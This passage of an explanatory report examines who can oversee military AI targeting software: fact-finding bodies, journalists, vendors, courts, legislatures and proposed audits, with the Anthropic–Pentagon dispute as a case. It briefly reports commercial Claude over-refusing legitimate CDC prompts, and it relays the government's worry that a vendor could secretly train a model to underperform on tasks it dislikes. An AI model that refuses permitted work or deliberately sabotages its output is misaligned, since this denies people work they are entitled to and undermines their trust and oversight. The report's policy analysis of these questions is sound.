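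States have hardly used the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The charity asked the commission to investigate, and the commission offered its services, but the United States and Afghanistan did not agree. The commission's first inquiry came in 2017, when the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked it to examine an explosion in eastern Ukraine that had killed a paramedic on one of the organization's patrols. Its experts were able to conclude that an anti-vehicle mine had caused the explosion because those who controlled the site let them work there. A government that wanted to show that its targeting software was not at fault could invite the commission to examine the logs, though none seems to have done so.

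### Journalists and monitoring groups

Journalists and monitoring groups can investigate without official permission. ProPublica reported that within days of the Minab strike, open-source investigators had found video indicating that an American-made Tomahawk missile was probably responsible. Nine months later, the Pentagon still had not released its own findings. Outside investigators can compare satellite images, identify fragments and interview families, often better than officials who never visit the site.

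Outside bodies can also show how fast a campaign is moving. Airwars found that American and Israeli forces hit 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, according to Wilbanks and Chappell, an average of 425 a day. Airwars called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict". The figure raises questions about how carefully anyone checked the targets, but it doesn't show how careful the checks were or how much of the speed came from AI.

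Outsiders usually need a leak to learn what happened inside a headquarters. Everything the public knows about Lavender's reported error rate comes from officers who talked to a journalist. Leaks come late and cover only what the source happened to see. The public learned of Maven's part in the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi from a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, published in March 2026. Sources also take serious risks. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst who gave documents about drone strikes to a reporter, received a prison sentence of almost four years in 2021.

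Human Rights Watch, which has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, can call a program unlawful without fearing for its budget or its access to ministers, but it can't suspend the program. Monitoring groups mostly have influence through the other bodies. They can give a legislator a question to ask, find a claimant for a court case, or tell a military assessor when and where an incident happened.

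### The bodies compared

The ratings below are judgements that combine each body's legal powers with what it has managed to do in practice.

| Body | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Power to compel | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | High, but the defence secretary can block it | Moderate | Subpoenas to outsiders | None |
| US Congress | High for a few committees | Low | Subpoenas if the majority agrees; control of money | Yes, by law or budget |
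| GAO | High, except for some intelligence | Moderate to high | Can sue for records | None |
| US courts | High in principle, but cases often end first | Low without experts | Strong | Yes in principle, rarely in military matters |
| Dutch, Norwegian, Canadian and British intelligence overseers | Very high for intelligence, low for strikes | Moderate to high | Strong legal rights of access | Some can stop data collection |
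| UN inquiries | None without the state's consent | Moderate | None | None |
| Fact-Finding Commission | Whatever the parties provide | Can hire experts | None | None |
| Journalists and monitoring groups | Leaks and released documents | High for public evidence | Only through disclosure lawsuits | None |

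## Can the companies that supply the software act as a check?

Most outside bodies lack either the technical skill to judge a targeting program or the power to stop one. The company that built the program seems to have both, because its engineers know which inputs cause the model to make errors and its managers can refuse to supply the next version. But a company can object only to misuse it knows about, and vendors often know very little about how a military uses their products.

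### What can a vendor see and control?

A vendor can forbid certain uses in its contract. It can also train a model to refuse some requests, run filters that block others, keep logs, change the model through updates or withdraw the service. Which of these measures work depends on who runs the servers. If a ministry uses a model on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can monitor requests and cut the ministry off. On a classified network, the ministry or a cleared cloud company usually runs the servers. If the network has no outside connection, the vendor delivers a copy of the model and may get no further information about it.

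The clearest public account of these limits comes from a lawsuit by the AI company Anthropic against the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude differs from Claude Gov, the version for national security users.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
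|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects some harmful use in real time and can sometimes intervene | Gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene |
| What Anthropic sees | Harmful use that its safeguards detect | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Terms of use | More restrictions | Fewer restrictions, and no technical means of enforcing them |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic can change the model or end access | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |

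Anthropic can change Claude Gov only by training a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. The company therefore has no technical influence after delivery, apart from whatever it has trained the model to do or refuse.

Refusals are a crude safeguard. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A similar refusal in a military system could do harm, because a model that won't discuss the effects of explosives can't help an analyst estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill.

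Wei and Shu worry that a military may be unable to find out why a supplier's model suppressed or altered an answer. On a classified network, the military can't see how the model works, and the supplier can't see what it is used for.

### How did Microsoft find out about misuse?

In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

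On 6 August, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Their sources said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets. Microsoft ordered a new review with outside lawyers, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

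Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content. They used Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith also thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's customer was using servers that Microsoft owned, which is about as much access as a vendor ever gets, yet the company's first review still missed the problem. Storage records show how much data a customer keeps but not whose voices are in it. They would reveal even less about a wrongly nominated target, because a program uses about the same computing power whether it flags a civilian or a fighter.

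The withdrawal also had limited effect. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the August article and planned to put it in Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to serve other parts of the Israeli military. The withdrawal showed that a large company would give up some military business over misuse, but journalists had to find the misuse first.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

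US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", the term that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made standard in January. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

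On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and said "we are very close here".

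On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law in that case was meant to deal with covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on contract terms. Pentagon rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while also negotiating the contract.

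A federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

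The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

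### What did other laboratories accept?

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published clauses allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", though OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But the published clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so it relied on the government's rules, whereas Anthropic had set its own limits.

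OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. If it can do this on classified systems, it will keep more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and outsiders can't test either company's description.

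xAI, the maker of Grok, reportedly accepted the "any lawful use" standard for classified work. The public still has trouble finding out what the companies agreed to. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which cover the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### Who should set the limits?

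The government's first argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline military business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. No commander could accept having to make that call during a missile attack.

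The government also argues that a company with strong moral objections to certain tasks might secretly train its next model to perform them badly. Testing might not reveal this, because nobody can fully explain how these models reach their answers. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon can prefer a supplier it trusts without proof that a company has sabotaged a model.

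Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding how its models behave and fail, and that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Such limits are comparable to an aircraft manufacturer's published weight limit, which doesn't give the manufacturer a veto over missions. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years, during which it gave the company a top secret facility clearance.

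Anthropic's argument is more convincing for its limit on unsupervised weapons than for its limit on mass surveillance. Whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon without supervision is largely a technical question, and the engineers who trained it have relevant evidence. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly on technical grounds too, but it mainly argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. That may well be true, and it is a reason for Congress to change the law. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz ask whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress should set such limits, and Nguyen favors Congress.

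The government's argument supports changing suppliers better than it supports the ban Hegseth announced. Barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military, would not make any targeting system safer. Lin pointed out that many technology vendors could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement.

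### How much could a vendor's refusal achieve?

Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have protected the shopkeeper in the earlier example. He wasn't American, and an officer approved him as a target, so the weapon was not autonomous. Villar argues that a limit on fully autonomous weapons wrongly treats a person's approval as the main safeguard. A company that wanted to prevent such deaths would have to set conditions on decision support, such as a minimum review time or a second source for every name. That would bring it closer to running military operations, and it could not check compliance on a classified network.

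A refusal also does little if a competitor will take the work, as Palantir did after Google left Project Maven in 2018. The Pentagon's technology chief said in September 2026 that 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest was due to follow within weeks. A military that can replace a vendor in about seven months can wait out most objections, although Anthropic's refusal did force a public argument about uses of AI that the company and the Pentagon had been discussing privately.

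A vendor can lose much more than its contract is worth. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

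Even asking a question can be risky for a supplier. Michael's risk assessment cited an occasion when Anthropic's leaders "questioned the use of their technology" in a military operation. An executive had apparently raised the matter with another company that supplied the military's software. The court record does not show whether the concern was technical or moral, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. Other vendors may decide it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models.

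Vendors also have a conflict of interest over faults in their own products. A company may lose sales by admitting that its model misidentifies people, so it has a reason to blame the analyst or the data. Its engineers are valuable witnesses, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their own product caused a death.

### Could contracts let public overseers in?

A contract could give inspectors the access that vendors lack. For software that influences the use of force, it could require the vendor and the ministry to:

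- let a named overseer, such as the inspector general or GAO, test the exact version in use with cases of its own choosing;
- send that overseer the vendor's test results, known faults and record of changes when the ministry receives them;
- keep old versions and decision logs for several years, so that investigators can rerun a disputed case;
- allow the vendor's staff to report a danger directly to the overseer without breaching the contract's confidentiality terms.

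The same duties must apply to every company in the supply chain. Claude Gov, for example, reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, so a clause in Anthropic's contract alone might not cover the company that holds the logs.

US government contracts already commonly let GAO examine a contractor's records that are directly relevant to the contract. But the standard wording does not require a contractor to create records it wouldn't normally keep, and Anthropic has no record of prompts it can't see. The new clause would therefore have to specify which records must exist and who must hold them.

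The risk scores in Claude Gov show how this might work. Suppose the monitor scores 200,000 prompts a month and marks 1,000 as high risk. If an inspector with the right clearance read a random 100 of those and found that four broke the rules, the estimate would be about 40 violations among the 1,000. The inspector should also sample the other 199,000 prompts, because the monitor will miss some violations. Sampling prompts would detect forbidden requests but not wrong targets. To find those, inspectors would still have to check targets against independent evidence.

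Such access would be compatible with the Pentagon's main demand. NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, is meant to prevent vendors from disabling or significantly changing a system in use without government approval, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain. An inspector can read logs or test a copy of the model without interrupting the system. Vendors may object that inspectors could expose trade secrets, but the contract can restrict copying and disclosure, as contracts for other sensitive technology do.

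The main weakness is that the ministry is a party to the contract. It could leave out the access clause, agree to weaken it later or decline to enforce it, and an overseer who did not sign the contract might have no right to complain. Congress could prevent this by requiring the clause by law and giving the overseer its own power to enforce it.

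## Is external oversight necessary?

Letting outsiders inspect targeting software costs money, takes analysts' time and increases the number of people who could leak secrets. If a military's own testers, lawyers and inspectors could find and stop harmful systems just as well, outside inspection would be hard to justify.

### Could the military do the job alone?

The people who work with a program every day know things that an outsider would need months to learn, such as which map is out of date or how a tired analyst reads a confidence score. They can also act at once. In the earlier audit example, an official stopped new nominations in the city on the day the auditors reported. An outside board that met monthly might have left the program running for weeks.

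The need for secrecy is another argument for leaving oversight to insiders. A target list can reveal who is informing on an armed group, and fighters who learn that a program looks for swapped phones will stop swapping them. Shared control can also cause confusion, because if a general and an outside body can both switch off a system, each may assume the other is watching it.

Commanders also have their own reasons to dislike software that picks the wrong people. Bombing a bus driver mistaken for a fighter wastes a bomb, leaves the real fighter free and turns the driver's neighbours against the force that killed him. The American commanders who told Hegseth to keep the civilian protection programme presumably understood this.

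All this supports strong internal oversight, which outside bodies would rely on for most of their data anyway. But the military's interest in weapons that work is a less reliable safeguard than it seems, because a military notices some mistakes much sooner than others. If the program misses a fighter who then ambushes a patrol, the unit finds out that day, but if it flags a civilian and the strike report lists him as a fighter, the strike looks successful in the military's records.

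A program could therefore get worse even if everyone is honest. The retrained version described earlier found more fighters but wrongly flagged twice as many civilians. A unit that was told only how many fighters were missed would see that number halve and ask for more updates like that one.

The military also holds the logs, the video and the intelligence, and it decides which reports of deaths to believe. The American record suggests that it misses or rejects most of the incidents that outside investigators find credible. Its internal safeguards can also be lost quickly; Hegseth made deep cuts to the testing office with a memo. A law protects an overseer better than a memo does, but only if it effectively limits who can dismiss the overseer. Inspectors general had legal protections but were still dismissed in January 2025.

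### What is the "double black box"?

The best-known argument for outside checks on secret AI comes from Ashley Deeks, a law professor who was deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes national security decision-making as one black box, because classification hides it from the public and often from Congress and the courts. An AI system whose users can't tell how it reached a recommendation is a second black box inside the first.

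When a military program is both secret and opaque, each problem makes the other harder to overcome. If a secret decision rests on human judgement, a committee with clearance can ask the analyst for the reasons, but an analyst who relied on an opaque program may not know them. When an opaque program isn't secret, such as one that scores loan applications, researchers can at least feed it thousands of invented cases and look for patterns, which they can't do with a program on a classified network.

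Deeks argues that this makes every part of oversight harder. Lawyers struggle to judge whether a tool complies with the law, officials struggle to judge whether its predictions are any good, and investigators may be unable to say who is responsible for a serious error. She thinks that secrecy can lead even officials acting in good faith into sloppiness and groupthink, and that outsiders with different jobs and ambitions help to correct this.

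The main proposal in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) is a law modelled on the rules for covert action. The president would have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk tool. It would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The president would notify certain congressional committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If this took too much of the president's time, cabinet members could sign instead.

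This law may not cover decision support. Deeks's general test, a significant risk of loss of life, would include a program that nominates people for attack. But her examples are tools that start the use of force by themselves or lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute someone. An administration that wanted to avoid signing could argue that an analyst's approval comes between the program and the strike, so the law should explicitly include target nomination.

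Deeks also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, a review process among the agencies' lawyers, and an expert board with access to classified information. She considers less obvious checks, such as allies. Those who fight alongside the United States may see some of its tools and can refuse to cooperate on any they distrust, though they would probably object in private.

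### What do critics say about Deeks's proposals?

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center agrees with most of Deeks's diagnosis but doubts some of her remedies. Patel points out that notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, such as sending troops abroad. Software that supports battlefield command may run continuously, and Congress would have to decide which of its outputs warrant notice. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate what they received. Deeks herself acknowledges that they may have little interest in trying, because both parties see AI as central to competition with China.

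The problem of constant use seems solvable, because a law could require notice only when the military first uses a program to nominate people, moves it to a new region, raises its permitted error rate or suspends it. That might produce a dozen notices a year for a program that makes thousands of recommendations a month.

The law professor Martin Lederman raised a more basic doubt at a September 2025 panel on Deeks's book. According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, he asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. He has a point, because the American military was undercounting civilian deaths before it had Maven. Much of the problem is therefore secrecy, and better access would help even if the software were simple. AI mainly adds scale, since a program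 can repeat one hidden error across hundreds of targets.

Some of the checks Deeks counted on have also weakened. She told the panel that technology companies had become less interested in ethics while she was writing the book. Lederman said that intelligence staff now had to "give the president the intel he wants or be fired", which makes it hard for government lawyers to restrain anyone.

### Why does Ben Green distrust the person at the screen?

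Militaries usually answer worries about targeting software by saying that a human approves every strike. Governments say much the same about the algorithms they use in courts, welfare offices and police stations. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world, none of them military. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require meaningful human involvement.

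Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to check government algorithms. People are mostly unable to do the checking that the policies expect of them, and the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms.

The first claim rests on experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Other studies that Green cites found that explaining an algorithm's reasoning can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The task is also odd, because agencies buy an algorithm that is supposed to predict better than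 their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

A case from Detroit illustrates the second flaw. Police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed the detectives, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green argues that human oversight policies let leaders and vendors take credit when an algorithm works and blame the operator when it doesn't. The officer who approved the shopkeeper in 20 seconds could easily be blamed in the same way.

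Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which doesn't remove the human but requires an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm before adopting it. The agency first writes a report on whether the decision needs human discretion, whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and whether experiments show that people make better decisions with it. These experiments would usually involve ordinary volunteers first and then the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or a democratically accountable body then reviews the report and can reject the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already works this way for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it.

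Suppose the defence ministry applied Green's scheme to its program for flagging suspected fighters. Deciding whether to attack someone takes a great deal of discretion, and 52% of the program's flags are wrong, so under the scheme humans should make that decision without the program. Choosing where analysts look next takes less discretion, so the program might assist with that if tests showed a benefit. The ministry's earlier rule, that a flag may open an inquiry but never count as an identification, fits this division well.

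### Is Green too pessimistic about human checking?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence on human oversight mixed, citing studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. They propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing the system must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk.

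The four conditions are useful because each suggests a different remedy. An analyst who has 20 seconds per name lacks knowledge, so the ministry should allow more time and show the underlying evidence. An analyst in the tenth hour of a night shift may lack self-control in this sense, and more evidence won't help. An analyst whose promotion depends on the number of approvals may not want to find mistakes.

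Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the software offers a set of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one. In some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. A targeting program that now gives one label and a score could instead show that a vehicle might be a missile launcher or a water truck.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine and to decide what the human is there to do. Catching errors is only one possible job. Like Green, they worry about blame, warning that where the law holds the nearest human liable, designers have a reason to keep someone in the system even if that person can't affect the result.

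Green relies mostly on experiments about civilian decisions, and the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than those experiments might suggest. But the two sides disagree less than it seems, because Green accepts that better design might improve human checking, and Sterz and colleagues accept that such checking often fails. Both positions imply that a ministry should measure how well its analysts catch errors before relying on them to do so.

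Military evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) note that the United States and Israel both give a human formal authority over every target the software suggests, but argue that incentives, time pressure and opaque systems make genuine control unlikely. An internal tester could measure some of these effects, but an official who has promised the minister faster targeting is poorly placed to judge the results, which is why Green's second stage matters.

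Green's scheme has its own weakness in wartime. A report written before adoption describes the program, the region and the workload at the time, and all three can change within weeks, so approval before use can't replace monitoring afterwards.

### Does secrecy rule outsiders out?

A military can show secret files to an overseer without publishing them. Governments often treat the two as the same when they object to outside scrutiny, but only a handful of reviewers with security clearance need to see the target files. This adds a small risk of a leak. The Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users, so a dozen reviewers would barely increase the number of people with access, though they might see more sensitive files than most users do.

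External reviewers with access to classified files can publish their conclusions without the evidence behind them. In 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had such access, published a report on the secret collection of Americans' phone records. It found that the programme had no adequate legal basis and had not made a concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

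Delaying publication also helps. Congress requires the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, and Patel notes that the public has learned a good deal from the redacted versions. A report on a mistaken strike could similarly come out once the unit had left the area and the informants were safe.

Publishing only totals is safer still. A ministry could publish a quarterly statement that analysts had approved 4,800 nominations, that auditors had checked 1,200 of them and found 29 mistakes, and that officials had restricted the program once. An enemy would learn roughly how much the military used the program, but not whom it flagged or why. Naming the city involved in the restriction would be riskier, because fighters there might work out that displaced families' phones were causing the program to make errors. The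 ministry could give that detail to legislators with security clearances at once and to the public a year later.

Review by people with security clearances has two limits. The public has to trust reviewers who can't reveal everything they saw, and the executive branch usually decides who gets clearance. A law creating a review body of this kind should set a deadline for clearing its staff and let someone independent hear appeals when clearance is denied.

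### Do outsiders know enough?

The shortage of skilled people is severe. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) observes that the European Union's AI Office has to get much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. An oversight body that hired its engineers from Palantir or the Pentagon would have the same problem. It could bar them from working on their former employers' products for two or three years, but then it would need more engineers.

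The military is also short of technical skill, as the seven vacant posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division showed. In a book extract in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks points out that engineers build values into an algorithm when they decide which outcomes it should prioritise. Lawyers and officials who lack technical knowledge will struggle to test those choices. If a lack of skill disqualified external overseers, it would also disqualify many internal ones.

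Much of the work also requires less knowledge of AI than one might expect. To find out how often a program is wrong, auditors need a random sample, good intelligence analysts, independent evidence and someone who understands statistics, but they don't need to know how the model works inside. They need that mainly to find the cause of an error or to predict how the model will behave somewhere new.

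In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes giving Congress its own technical office, with cleared staff and secure computers. The majority and minority parties would each have some of the staff, so that both had experts they trusted. O'Keefe also argues that it is much easier to assess claims about a particular AI system than to write rules in advance for every possible one. This is a reason to let outsiders examine specific systems.

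### What if rivals accept no limits?

An article in War on the Rocks raises the question of whether policymakers should bind themselves to stricter standards than the law requires if AI gives adversaries a decisive advantage. Küsters and Conradie favour tighter human control but take this worry seriously. They think Western limits make strategic sense only alongside international commitments that each side can verify, because one-sided limits would put the country that adopted them at a disadvantage and bring little humanitarian benefit.

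The objection is much stronger against a ban than against an inspection. A country that accepts a ban loses a useful weapon even if nobody else cheats, whereas one that lets auditors check 300 past targets loses only some staff time.

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave military reasons for limits on AI. It warned that adversaries would poison data and exploit brittle models, and it proposed that AI systems be required to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before a company wins a contract. It also argued that limits become harder to impose once programmes have political supporters and units depend on the product.

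The power to pause a system does weaken military capability, and for missile defence this could lead to deaths. The group's own proposal for a minimum of five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous attack excludes time-critical defensive systems. An outside body's power over decision support could likewise exclude such systems and cover only target nomination, where most strikes can wait.

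### Which new bodies would help most?

*Notice to legislators* would require the fewest resources of the proposals, and Deeks's version would make a named person responsible for each high-risk tool. The proposal's main weakness is that the executive writes the notice and could tell a committee that a program was necessary and lawful without disclosing its error rate. The law should therefore specify which figures each notice must contain.

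O'Keefe would go further and forbid AI in certain high-risk areas unless Congress passes a law approving the particular system. This would give legislators a veto, but a deadlocked Congress could block a good program for years. O'Keefe's examples are mostly domestic, such as criminal investigations and prosecutions. The proposal would suit a new kind of targeting system better than a monthly update to an existing one.

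*A standing review board* could examine systems throughout their use. Deeks would model it on the privacy board. Patel considers an independent body with security clearance critical, but says the privacy board would need a much wider mission and more resources to cover national security AI. The privacy board also shows the danger of putting an overseer inside the executive branch. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few to take most formal decisions. A new board would need protection from dismissal that courts would uphold, or members whom the legislature appoints. It could also have the power to pause target nomination for two weeks, unless the defence minister overruled it in writing and told the legislature.

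A mandatory outside audit would produce the best figures on error rates. A law could enforce the audit by making approval of a targeting program expire after a year unless an auditor chosen by the legislature delivered a report. The ministry would then have a strong reason to hand over the logs on time, because withholding them would end its right to use the program.

*An independent investigator* would examine serious incidents after the fact. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for records of decisions across a system's whole life, to support "independent review, not just internal record keeping". For example, the Dutch Safety Board, which is independent of the defence ministry, investigated a mortar shell explosion that killed two Dutch soldiers during training in Mali in 2016. It found that the ministry had bought the shells in a hurry and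 skipped some of its own safety checks. The defence minister and the chief of defence resigned within a week of the report. But the dead were the country's own soldiers, and a report on foreign civilians might have caused much less outrage.

*An international body* would be the overseer most independent of any single military, but states would have to let it in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, which can't refuse, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Software would be harder to inspect than a chemical plant because a military can copy, hide or change it in minutes. Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, expects countries to develop most norms at home in the near term, with small groups of like-minded states following their own values. Such a group could start by letting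 each member's auditors observe the other members' tests.

| Proposal | Access | Independence from the military | Speed | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to legislators | Whatever the law says a notice must contain | High, but depends on the party in control | Days | Only through a new law or the budget |
| Approval by the legislature | High before adoption, weaker afterwards | High, but depends on the party in control | Months or years | Strong before adoption |
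| Cleared review board | High if the law opens the logs to it | High only if officials can't dismiss its members | Days or weeks | A short pause, if the law allows it |
| Mandatory outside audit | High for the sampled cases | High if the legislature chooses the auditor | Months | Strong if approval expires without an audit |
| Incident investigator | High for one incident | High | Months, with early warnings in days | None |
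| International body | Whatever each state permits | Very high | Months or years | None |

A country that could set up only one of these should probably choose the audit with an expiry date. It needs the fewest new institutions, since most democracies already have a national auditor, and the ministry can't block it by doing nothing. A board would act faster but would take years to set up. Neither would replace an official inside the military who can stop a program the same day.

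### Does the law require external oversight?

International humanitarian law doesn't require anyone outside a government to approve or monitor targeting software, and AI laws mostly don't cover the military. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also excludes national defence. American law requires the Pentagon to report civilian deaths and some other matters to Congress, but the Pentagon doesn't need outside approval to adopt a targeting program.

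European human rights law comes closest to requiring external oversight, although it covers only some operations abroad. In *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had failed to investigate civilian deaths in Iraq properly because its investigators were not independent of the military chain of command. In 2021 the court accepted Germany's investigation of the 2009 air strike near Kunduz, in which civilian prosecutors had examined the colonel's decision to order it. This duty to investigate arises after a death and does not give anyone the right to test the software beforehand.

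One argument that a military should accept outside oversight is that outsiders can make oversight more effective. They have repeatedly found deaths that the American military missed, so there is a strong case for letting them help detect harm. The case for letting them stop a system is weaker, because insiders can act faster and know more about what would be lost by stopping it. No study seems to have compared similar targeting programs with and without outside oversight, so nobody can say how many lives such oversight would save.

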